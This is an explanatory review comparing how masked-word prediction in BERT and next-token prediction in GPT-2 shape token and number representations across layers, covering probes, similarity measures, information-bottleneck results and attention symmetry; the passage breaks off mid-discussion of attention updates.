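# Masked-word prediction and next-token prediction: how the training objective shapes word and number representations in language models

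## How BERT and GPT-2 are trained, and how their representations are measured

BERT, published by Google in 2018, and GPT-2, published by OpenAI in 2019, are early and much-studied language models, neural networks that learn from text by predicting parts of it. Both process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a number. At every stage of processing, they hold a vector for each token, a list of several hundred numbers that researchers call the token's representation. BERT is trained by masked language modelling, which hides some tokens and has the model predict them from the text on both sides. GPT-2 is trained by next-token prediction, so it predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

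Masked-word prediction and next-token prediction are training objectives. Training adjusts a network only to improve its score on the objective, so we would expect the objective to affect the network's vectors. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, included BERT and GPT-2 in their study of the numbers one to nine "to isolate the effect of training objectives". Whether comparing the two models can isolate that effect depends on how Google and OpenAI built them, and on what it means for a model to represent a number.

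### Tokens, vectors, layers and attention

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's starting vector in a table and adds a vector for the token's position. In the smaller versions of BERT and GPT-2, these vectors have 768 entries. At this stage, the vector for "12" is the same in every sentence, except for differences due to position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, with each layer taking the previous layer's output as its input.

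Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions that position can attend to, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to its vector. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. Both parts add to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, so a vector midway through the layers is roughly a running total of the input and what the layers have added so far.

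BERT and GPT-2 are both Transformers, the name for this layered design. Their main structural difference is which parts of the text each position can draw on. BERT is an encoder, which here means a Transformer with bidirectional attention, so every position can draw on the whole text. GPT-2 is a decoder with causal attention, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

To make a prediction, the model compares a final-layer vector h with one vector per vocabulary item and turns the scores into probabilities. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, write this as

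p = softmax(Eᵀh)

where E is the table of vocabulary vectors and softmax is the function that converts scores into positive numbers summing to one. GPT-2 rescales h first, and BERT passes it through a small trained prediction head. Yom Din and colleagues also point out that training optimises only the final vectors directly. The vectors in the layers below, which most studies of representation look at, take shape as a by-product.

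### The two losses

A loss is a penalty that training tries to make small. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, break the probability of a text into a chain of conditional probabilities, one per token. Taking logarithms gives the loss:

L(next-token) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The actual next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. According to Hugging Face's GPT-2 model card, the targets are the input text shifted by one token, and an attention mask lets position i use only inputs 1 to i. One pass over a text therefore gives a prediction at every position.

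This arrangement breaks down with bidirectional attention, because the answer would be sitting in the input. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe the problem as each word being able to "see itself" through the layers. Their solution is to corrupt the input and score the model on the corrupted places:

L(masked) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̂), summed over the selected positions i

Here x̂ is the corrupted text. The procedure selects 15% of token positions at random. It replaces the token at a selected position with a special mask symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random token 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. Over the whole text, 12% of positions therefore hold mask symbols, 1.5% hold random tokens, and 1.5% hold unchanged tokens that the model must still predict.

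BERT uses the 80/10/10 split because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model on ordinary text. A model trained only on mask symbols could learn poor vectors for visible tokens. With the split, any visible token might be a random replacement or a word the model has to predict, so the network has to maintain a usable vector for every token. Devlin and colleagues tested how much this matters by using the mask symbol every time. After further training of the whole network, accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 84.3%, compared with 84.2% for the split. The frozen vectors did worse as input to a separate system for tagging names, scoring 94.0 compared with 94.9 for the split.

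The two losses have a common form, although the training procedures differ. In *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning*, Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) treat masked language modelling as matching an encoded context to the vector of a target word, and note that GPT-2's objective fits the same framework. The objectives differ in the context that the model encodes and the word that it has to match.

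### One sentence, two jobs

Take the sentence "The box holds 12 eggs", and suppose that each word in it is one token.

GPT-2 predicts "12" from the vector above "holds", which can draw on "The box holds" but not on "eggs". Many continuations fit, so the best the model can do is spread its probability over them. At the next step, it predicts "eggs" from the vector above "12", which can draw on "The box holds 12". It helps if this vector encodes that a plural noun is due, that the noun names something people put in boxes, and perhaps that eggs come in dozens. The exact identity of the number is worth keeping only to the extent that it helps predict "eggs" or a later token.

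In "The box holds 12 eggs", BERT's training procedure selects "12" for prediction in 15% of passes. Usually it replaces "12" with a mask symbol, and the model has to predict "12" from the vector at that position. The word "eggs" is still visible, which narrows the options considerably. Occasionally the procedure substitutes a random token, as in "The box holds river eggs", or leaves "12" in place, and the model still has to predict "12" from the vector there. In the other 85% of passes, the model makes no prediction at that position, and the vector for "12" affects training only as context for predictions at other positions, for instance when "eggs" is masked.

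In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) note that a left-to-right model predicts the token xₜ from the final vector of xₜ₋₁, while a masked model predicts xᵢ from the final vector at position i. They add that every token's vector also supplies information to other positions, and that the balance between these two roles varies by model and layer.

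In the last layer, GPT-2's vector for "12" is a prediction of the following word, while BERT's is a reconstruction of "12" itself. If the GPT-2 vector holds less information about the number twelve, that could mean that next-token prediction teaches less about numbers, or only that the last layer has shifted from representing "12" to predicting the next word, "eggs".

The two models' vectors can't be matched exactly. One could compare the positions where each model predicts "12", but GPT-2 makes that prediction from its vector above "holds", which has no access to the number. Yom Din and colleagues replaced the token with the mask symbol before reading BERT's vectors. This suits a study of predictions, but it hides the number from the model, so it wouldn't work for studying how BERT represents a visible "12". Hu and colleagues left the number in place and read its vector three quarters of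 the way up the stack. Reading below the top layer probably reduces the readout's influence on the vector, though how much would have to be measured. Because the number is left visible, the loss shapes the BERT vectors under study mostly indirectly, since in training it scores the vector above an unaltered token at only 1.5% of positions.

### What else differs between the released models

The usual reason for pairing the smallest GPT-2 with the base version of BERT is that they are close in size. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, chose the base, case-preserving BERT because it came closest to GPT-2 in number of layers and vector length. The pairing controls for little besides size, as the specifications in Devlin and colleagues and Radford and colleagues show.

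| | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (smallest) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 12 layers, 768 dimensions, 110 million parameters | 12 layers, 768 dimensions, 117 million parameters |
| Attention | Bidirectional | Causal |
| Training text | BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words) | WebText, 40 GB from about 8 million web documents, Wikipedia removed |
| Tokenizer | WordPiece, 30,000 tokens | Byte-level byte pair encoding, 50,257 tokens |
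| Second training task | Next-sentence prediction | None |
| Tokens that give a training signal | 15% | All |
| Layer normalisation | After each part of a layer | Before each part, and once more at the end |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

The training texts differ more than their word counts suggest. About three quarters of BERT's text is Wikipedia. OpenAI collected GPT-2's text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removed Wikipedia to avoid overlap with test material. Wikipedia has many dates, populations and measurements, while the web pages have a different mix of numbers, including prices, scores and list numbers. Any difference in how the two models arrange number vectors could therefore come from the training text.

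The BERT and GPT-2 tokenizers both build their vocabularies from frequent character sequences, but they use different rules, so they can split a long number into different pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer also includes the space before a word or number in its token, so "12" at the start of a text is a different token from "12" after a space.

BERT has a second loss, next-sentence prediction. The model receives two stretches of text and has to judge whether the second followed the first in the source, which it did in half the cases. To support this, BERT adds a vector to every token marking which stretch it belongs to, which GPT-2 does not do. The two models also differ in where they apply layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard spread. Its placement can change how large the vectors grow between layers, and this can affect geometric measures.

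Some of these differences follow from the objective. Next-token prediction at every position needs causal attention, because otherwise the model would have access to the tokens it is predicting. Masked language modelling could run under causal attention, but it would lose the right-hand context that motivated it. On a strict definition, attention direction might therefore count as part of the objective. The masking rule also determines the share of tokens that give a training signal. Google and OpenAI could have chosen the training text, tokenizer, second task and normalisation differently without changing the objective.

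Devlin and colleagues give some idea of how big such side effects can be. They trained two reduced versions of their base model on the same text. Both left out next-sentence prediction, and the second also worked left to right, predicting the next token. They measured the scores after further training on each task.

| Task | Full BERT | Without next-sentence prediction | Left-to-right as well |
|---|---|---|---|
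| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 88.4 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 86.7 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 88.5 | 87.9 | 77.8 |

On MRPC and SQuAD the switch to left-to-right training costs about nine or ten points and the second task next to nothing. On QNLI it's the reverse: dropping next-sentence prediction costs 3.5 points, and changing objective and attention together costs another 0.6. A comparison of the released models on QNLI could easily have credited masking with an effect that belonged to the sentence task. (Later work found next-sentence prediction ineffective, according to the survey by Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020), *Which \*BERT?*, so even this side effect may depend on the rest of the recipe.)

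When Devlin and colleagues added a newly initialized bidirectional network on top of the left-to-right model, its SQuAD score rose from 77.8 to 84.9, recovering about seven of the ten lost points. Much of the loss seems to come from the model's lack of right-hand context when it is used, and less from anything it failed to learn from its training objective. The same addition slightly lowered the left-to-right model's scores on the other tasks. A model's task score can fall by ten points with little change in its number vectors, and the vectors can change substantially with little effect on the score.

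A direct comparison of BERT with GPT-2 is more informative when the models agree than when they differ. If they arrange numbers similarly despite all these differences, the similarity is probably robust, since the differences are unlikely to cancel out. If they arrange numbers differently, the comparison alone can't show which difference is responsible. Isolating the effect of the objective requires models that are otherwise matched, like those Voita and colleagues trained with the same architecture, dataset and starting parameters.

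### Measuring the vectors

**Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Most claims that a model represents two words or numbers as "similar" are based on the cosine between their vectors.

**Anisotropy** is the degree to which vectors point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly, and it can make raw cosines misleading. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Adding (0, 10) to both leaves the difference between them unchanged but raises their cosine to 0.98, because they now share a large component. Ethayarajh measures anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words in a layer, which is near 0 when directions spread evenly and near 1 when all the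 vectors point in nearly the same direction. He then subtracts this baseline from his other cosine measurements. In his example, a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the word hardly changes with context, but if they average 0.99, the word's own vectors are less alike than those of random words, so context is changing them a lot. Since anisotropy differs between models and between layers, cosines from BERT and GPT-2 can't be compared directly without this correction.

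**Linear probes** are simple classifiers or regressions that learn to read a property off the vectors while the model itself stays fixed. In the form that Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use, with h̄ as the average vector:

p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b) for a category, such as odd or even

ŷ = wᵀ(h − h̄) + b₀ for a quantity, such as the size of a number

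A high probe score is hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes extracted a fair amount of information from networks with random parameters. A probe can also memorise labels, so the standard check, from Hewitt and Liang, is a control task that gives each word type a random label. Selectivity is the score on the real labels minus the score on the random ones, so a probe that scores 95% on the first and 80% on the second has a selectivity of 15 points. Memorisation is a particular risk with small sets of numbers. A linear probe can nearly always split nine vectors in 768 dimensions into any two groups, such as odd and even, or 1, 4 and 7 and the rest. A perfect fit to nine digits is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode a property unless the probe also works on numbers it was not trained on.

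**Canonical correlation analysis** compares two whole sets of vectors, X and Y, for the same tokens. It looks for a direction in each set such that the projections correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all directions a and b

It then repeats the search for further directions uncorrelated with those it has found, and averages the correlations. A value of 1 means a linear map turns one set into the other. Hu and colleagues use a version that first reduces each set to its main axes of variation. Voita and colleagues use a version that weights the directions by importance, and apply it to more than 100,000 tokens. The amount of data matters because the method finds near-perfect correlations in pure noise when there are about as many dimensions as data points.

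**Procrustes alignment** is stricter. It may rotate one set of points, move it and scale it uniformly, and it reports the mismatch that remains:

M² = min ‖sXR + t − Y‖², over all scales s, rotations R and shifts t

Canonical correlation analysis can give two models' representations a perfect score even when Procrustes alignment shows a difference between them, and both results can be correct. For example, a linear map can stretch the corners of a square into the corners of a rectangle three times as long as it is wide, so canonical correlation analysis gives a score of 1. No rotation or uniform scaling can do this, so Procrustes alignment leaves some error.

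### What it means for a concept to be "encoded"

Papers on this subject often write that a model "encodes" parity or magnitude, and the word covers claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it. This shows only that the information is available. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors.

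Researchers can also claim that a concept is laid out geometrically, for example that the numbers one to nine fall in order along a line or a curve. Cosines and Procrustes alignment provide evidence about this. An orderly layout describes the arrangement of the whole set, whereas a probe needs only one direction that predicts the concept. However, finding an orderly layout doesn't show whether the model uses it.

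The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept. Establishing this requires an intervention, in which researchers remove or alter the information and see whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes all the information that could be decoded from a system from the part that later computations use. It cites a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise.

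In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer Transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could decode nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 on harder versions of the task, yet deleting the directions it relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one. Further interventions suggested that the depth and distance directions help attention find the right bracket, so it would be too strong to call them unused.

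In large models, too, how well a category can be decoded can differ from how much its direction influences predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept's category was linearly decodable in all four models tested. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions also had a fair influence on word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked reasonably well, but the same kind of direction had only a weak influence on predictions.

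The way number vectors are arranged can also differ from the way a model uses them, so an accurate plot of the vectors can suggest the wrong mechanism. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a next-token model, which of two two-digit numbers was larger. The number vectors lay on a curve, but to compare them the model relied largely on a single straight direction for each number. Copying only the component along that direction from one prompt into another changed the model's answers.

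None of these methods directly measures what the objective rewards. Wang and colleagues try to address this by measuring how much of the next-token loss's sensitivity lies along the directions a probe has found, compared with random directions and with a control task. They followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The first clear peak in this sensitivity came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. This is stronger evidence of a link between the next-token loss and particular concepts than a probe on a finished model can provide. They did not run the same analysis on a masked model, so the results do not yet compare the two objectives.

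There is less evidence that GPT-2 uses the orderly layout of its number representations than that the layout exists. According to Hindupur and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues found orderly number representations when they traced in detail how GPT-2 handles "greater than", and suspected that these contributed to the ability, but could not show it by intervention.

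## One Transformer trained on both objectives: what each layer keeps and discards

To avoid the confounds in comparing BERT with GPT-2, Voita and colleagues trained the same Transformer architecture on the same text, separately for next-token prediction, masked language modelling and translation. They then followed each token's vector from layer to layer.

### Three models from one starting point

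The design has six layers, with vectors of 512 entries. The training text came from two translation collections, one with 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs and the other with 40.8 million English–French pairs. Voita and colleagues held back 2.8 million of the English–French pairs for analysis. The two language models used only the English sentences. The translation model also needed the German or French ones, but the analysis covers only its encoder, the half that processes the English.

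All three models had the same vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and the same random initial parameters. Voita and colleagues repeated the experiments with other random initial parameters and with training sets from 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs, and the findings held in every case. Their published curves come from the full English–German set.

Training the same Transformer on both objectives removes the differences in training text, tokenizer, size and second training task that exist between BERT and GPT-2. The masked and next-token models still differ in the direction of attention and the share of tokens that give a training signal. The setup also adds a small difference in training length, because the masked model trained for a million steps, following BERT's recipe, while the other two trained until they stopped improving.

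### The information bottleneck

Voita and colleagues took their expectations from the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and co-workers put forward in 1999. It relies on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about A, and H(A | B) is what remains of it once B is known. Suppose a network has to predict an output Y from an input X. According to the theory, a good internal representation X̃ keeps what helps to predict Y and drops the rest of X, which amounts to maximising

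I(X̃; Y) − β I(X̃; X)

where β sets the cost of keeping information about the input. Nobody adds this formula to the training of a language model. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky argued in 2015 that layered networks move towards its optimum anyway. Each layer works only from the output of the layer below, so a layer as a whole can lose information about the input but can't regain it. What it can afford to lose depends on Y, and Y differs between objectives.

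On this account, a next-token model should discard information about the current token that doesn't help predict later ones, while a masked model should represent the token's identity in its final layer. In a single token's vector, unlike in a whole layer, information about the token can fall and then rise again, because attention brings in information from other positions.

### Estimating how much of a token survives

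Mutual information is easy to compute from counts of discrete events and hard to compute for vectors with 512 continuous entries. Earlier work had cut each neuron's activity into bins, which is practical for layers of about a dozen neurons. Voita and colleagues used clusters instead:

1. They took the 1,000 most frequent tokens and collected the vectors for 5 million occurrences of them, at every layer of every model.
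2. At each layer, they sorted these vectors into 10,000 clusters of nearby points.
3. They replaced each vector with the label of its cluster, which turned the layer into a discrete variable C.
4. They counted how often each token T fell into each cluster, and computed the mutual information from the counts:

I(C; T) = Σ p(c, t) log [ p(c, t) / (p(c) p(t)) ]

With 1,000 equally common tokens, the score ranges from zero, if every cluster contains the same mixture of tokens, to about 10 bits, if each cluster contains only one kind. The average cluster holds 500 vectors, so the score depends on whether occurrences of the same token lie near each other. It can miss information about a token's identity that has little effect on the distances between vectors.

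### Identity fades in one model and returns in the other

In the next-token model, information about the current token falls steadily from the bottom layer to the top. In the translation model it falls more gradually, presumably because producing the German translation still requires information about each English word. In the masked model it falls at first and then recovers in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

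For that measurement, they gave the masked model ordinary text with nothing hidden, so the input token was also the correct prediction, and the late recovery could reflect information about either. To separate the two, they looked only at positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one. At those positions, information about the input token kept falling while information about the original token rose. The upper layers therefore seem to be building the model's prediction for that position, which in ordinary text will usually match the word already there. Similarly, in the next-token model, information about the current token falls as information about the next one rises, but the two phases are less distinct.

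A second test, which did not estimate mutual information, gave almost the same curves. Voita and colleagues picked 100 words, took 1,000 occurrences of each, and mixed in 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar starting vectors. For "is", these words include "are", "was" and "were". At each layer they checked how many of a vector's nearest neighbours were occurrences of the same word. In a plot of these four verbs, their occurrences mix together in the upper layers of the next-token and translation models, but separate again in the masked model.

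Voita and colleagues also compared whole models with canonical correlation analysis, using every token in 5,000 sentences. Models with different objectives differed much more than models with the same objective and different random starting values, so random variation in training can't explain the contrast. The masked model was closer to the translation model than to the next-token model. They offer two reasons, which the experiment can't separate: masked prediction and translation both use the whole sentence as context, and both concentrate on the token at hand.

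Much of the difference between the two language models' top layers comes from which token each model has to predict. Their lower layers are more alike, since both models lose information about the current token as they take in context. Hu and colleagues read their number vectors three quarters of the way up. At about that depth, the six-layer masked model begins to reconstruct the current token's identity, while the next-token model is still losing information about it. Comparing two models at equal depth can therefore mean comparing them at different stages of processing.

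### Neighbouring words, syntax and rare tokens

The same nearest-neighbour test can also measure how much the similarity between vectors depends on the preceding and following words. In the next-token model, the influence of the preceding word declines towards the top layer, while that of the following word, which the model has to predict, grows. In the masked model, the influence of both words grows up to the second layer and then declines.

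To study syntax, Voita and colleagues used supertags, which are labels from combinatory categorial grammar that record what a word combines with on each side. A transitive verb such as "holds" has the tag (S\NP)/NP, which means it takes a noun phrase on its right, then one on its left, and forms a sentence. The next-token model first builds up information about the part of the tag that concerns words to the left, then loses it as it builds up information about the part that concerns words to the right. In the masked model, the tag as a whole matters less in the higher layers. A probe that reads only the top layer could therefore miss syntactic information that was present in the middle layers.

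Voita and colleagues proposed this as a reason masked models had made better starting points for other language tasks. The top of a next-token model represents the current word and the words before it poorly because it has discarded information about them, and it can't represent later words well because it has no access to them.

To measure a token's influence, the researchers blocked the other positions from attending to it at one layer and recorded how much the vectors at those positions changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than common ones. Their influence was extreme at every layer of the next-token model, but in the lower layers of the masked model they were not the most influential tokens. One possible explanation is that masked training corrupts the input, so it is risky to rely heavily on a single unusual token before taking its context into account.

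Voita and colleagues tested this by training new next-token and translation models with word dropout, which replaced each input token with a random one 10% of the time. The extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared, even though the next-token model still predicted the next token from left-hand context alone. This difference between the models can therefore come from corrupted input, without masked prediction or right-hand context. That could matter for numbers, since most individual numbers are rare tokens, although they did not examine numbers separately.

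### How far the experiment isolates the objective

The models are small, even compared with BERT and GPT-2, and were trained on separate sentences instead of long documents. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is difficult to estimate from samples of high-dimensional vectors, which is partly why they used canonical correlation analysis and nearest neighbours. The results of these methods all depend on how prominent a property is in the arrangement of the vectors.

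A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has erased a token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that Transformer language models map different input texts to different sequences of vectors. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact input from those vectors. The proof depends on some conditions, all of which GPT-2 meets, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). When a token's identity seems to vanish from the upper layers, it has become harder to find by clustering or with a simple probe, but a more elaborate method could still recover it.

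The more serious limit for comparing the objectives is that attention direction changed along with the loss. Some later work treats right-hand context as an advantage in itself. In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) prove that bidirectional representations hold at least as much information about the input as left-to-right ones. But their proof compares a left-to-right vector with the same vector joined to a right-to-left one. Adding a second vector can't reduce the information, so the result is close to automatic. BERT instead has to fit both directions into one vector per token, of the same length as GPT-2's. Kowsher and colleagues also estimated higher mutual information in bidirectional models such as RoBERTa than in left-to-right models such as GPT-2, but those models differ in training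 data and design, and had been trained further on specific tasks.

### Does identity return in released models?

The most distinctive result for masked training is that later layers recover token identity, but two studies from 2025 did not find this in released models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes on 25 models to predict a word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. The table gives the probes' accuracy on English text, in percent, at five depths.

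| Model | Objective | Bottom | 25% | 50% | 75% | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | Masked | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT (large) | Masked | 89.6 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | Next token | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Next token | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Next token | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

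BERT base and GPT-2 follow nearly the same downward path, and BERT's accuracy keeps falling through the top layer. The partial recovery appears in Gemma 2, a next-token model. These probes have low selectivity. For BERT base, accuracy on the real labels is only 9 to 13 points higher than on random labels, which undermines any claim that the vectors group "walk" with "walked". Low selectivity matters less for token identity, because a probe can learn a random label for each word form only if the vectors distinguish the forms. Accuracy on the random labels also falls, from about 76% to 41% in BERT base and from 74% to 41% in GPT-2. Accuracy on inflection, such as tense or plural, stayed above 90% at all five depths in both models.

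*Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (Wang, Ding and Zou, 2025) trained a linear map to recover every token of a text from a model's vectors. In RoBERTa-large, a masked model, recovery declined gradually from the first layer to the last. In OPT-2.7B, a next-token model, it rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The low recovery in OPT's earliest layers probably reflects the linear map more than missing information, because the vectors there have barely changed since the model looked them up in its embedding table.

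In a comparison of seven models, the masked models recovered tokens better than the next-token models. On news articles, the score for recovering the right tokens was 0.88 for RoBERTa-large and 0.82 for OPT, the best of the five next-token models. But the advantage depends on the measure. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had the highest token-recovery score (0.89) but the lowest score on BLEU-1, another measure of word overlap (0.54).

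Several things could explain why the recovery is missing. Voita and colleagues studied frequent words, whereas rare words caused most of the errors in Li and Subramani's probes. Nearest neighbours and linear probes can give different results for the same vectors. BERT also has a small prediction head above its last layer, which might do some of the reconstruction after the last probed layer. None of these studies tests the explanations against each other. For now, the evidence is stronger for the loss of identity in the lower layers than for its recovery at the top.

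It is also unclear whether keeping a token's identity is beneficial. Wang, Ding and Zou treat recoverability as a measure of understanding and report that further training to increase it raised OPT's accuracy at classifying news from 70.6% to 76.0%. But *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that, across 47 models, better performance went with a smaller share of information about the current token and a larger share about the words just before it. This correlation doesn't show that discarding identity causes the better performance.

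### Compression in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, looked at compression more broadly. They passed Wikipedia text through BERT base, Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M. Pythia is a next-token Transformer, and Mamba is a next-token model that replaces attention with a running state updated at each token. At each layer they measured how widely the token vectors of a text spread out, using an entropy:

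S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th main direction. S is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions and close to zero when one direction dominates. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout its layers. Pythia's dropped sharply in the middle layers, then rose again. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to next-token training, which they argue leads the network to filter out non-local detail in the middle layers.

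Of five image models tested as a check, four showed no such valley, including two that learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. The fifth, AIM, which predicts the next patch in a sequence, did show one. This makes it unlikely that the valley is peculiar to text, and it fits the idea that the objective is responsible. But the image models also differ in many other ways. Mamba, too, learns by next-token prediction, yet its entropy curve was much flatter than Pythia's, so next-token prediction alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the valley.

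Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the valley to a single token. They found that in the middle layers of next-token Transformers, the first token's vector grows enormously, often to a thousand times its usual length or more, and proved that this forces the entropy down. For example, 100 mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an entropy of 4.6, using natural logarithms. Lengthening the first to 1,000 reduces the entropy to about 0.0015, even though the other 99 vectors don't change.

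When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward part added to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. So the valley is poor evidence that a next-token model discards information about ordinary words in its middle layers. This result also weakens the parallel with Voita and colleagues, whose curves follow individual tokens and show their identity fading through the last layer, with no recovery after the middle.

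The usefulness of middle layers depends less on the objective. Skean and colleagues tested BERT and next-token models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. For both kinds of model, some intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. Li and Subramani counted how many directions account for most of the variation in word vectors, and their results did not divide by objective either. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the number dropped sharply in the middle layers, alongside unusually large activations. In Gemma 2, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which are also next-token models, it fell gradually, as it did in BERT.

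## What each objective does to attention weights and to the mask token

Comparing finished models can show that their vectors differ, but not how training produced the difference. Two studies start from the training step. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, examine how the weights that control attention change when a model may use text on both sides of the word it predicts. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, examine the mask symbol, which BERT receives only in training.

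### One matrix for queries and keys

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which run side by side with separate weights. A head multiplies each token's vector by one learned matrix, W_q, to get a query, and by another, W_k, to get a key. How much position i draws on position j depends on the dot product of i's query and j's key. The two matrices only affect this score through their product, so Saponati and colleagues combine them into one:

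W = W_q W_kᵀ

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the token vectors entering the layer. A softmax then turns the scores for position i into weights. If W is symmetric, meaning it equals its mirror image across the diagonal, the score from "12" to "eggs" is the same as the score from "eggs" to "12".

Training changes W in small steps. Adding a small multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ, the grid of all products between an entry of xᵢ and an entry of xⱼ, raises score(i, j). Each update is a weighted sum of such grids:

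ΔW ∝ Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼᵀ, where j runs over the positions that i may use as context

The number βᵢⱼ is positive if drawing more on j would have improved the prediction at i, and negative if it would have made the prediction worse. With bidirectional attention, each token in a pair can serve as context for the other, so the pair contributes two terms:

βᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼᵀ + βⱼᵢ xⱼ xᵢᵀ

The second grid is the mirror image of the first, so the sum is symmetric if the two β values are equal. With causal attention, only the later token can attend to the earlier one, so the pair contributes one term without its mirror image.

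Suppose that "12" has the vector (1, 0) and "eggs" has (0, 1). Writing a matrix row by row, with a slash between the rows:

- "eggs" draws on "12": (0 0 / 1 0)
- "12" draws on "eggs": (0 1 / 0 0)

Bidirectional training with equal β values adds the symmetric matrix (0 1 / 1 0). If "eggs" is only half as useful for predicting "12" as "12" is for predicting "eggs", bidirectional training adds (0 0.5 / 1 0), which is still mostly symmetric. Causal training adds only (0 0 / 1 0).

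To put a number on this, Saponati and colleagues split W into a symmetric part S = ½(W + Wᵀ) and a remainder N = ½(W − Wᵀ), and compare their sizes:

s = (‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖W‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The three updates in the example score 1, 0.8 and 0. One-sided training therefore leads to an absence of symmetry. It doesn't lead to the opposite extreme of −1, where every entry is the negative of its mirror image. (The printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which doesn't fit the range of −1 to 1 that the paper gives for the score. Comparisons between models don't depend on it.)

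The derivation simplifies attention by leaving out the softmax and treating W as if training adjusted it directly. It also assumes that βᵢⱼ and βⱼᵢ are similar. This assumption produces the symmetry, but it's easy to think of exceptions, since a word can be a strong clue to its neighbour even when the neighbour is a weak clue to the word.

BERT predicts only 15% of tokens, so in a single pass a pair contributes both terms only if both tokens are in that 15%. By the paper's formula, that gives about 18 matched terms for every 100 unmatched ones. But mask symbols replace most of the predicted tokens, and elsewhere the same paper assumes that a masked token contributes little as context.

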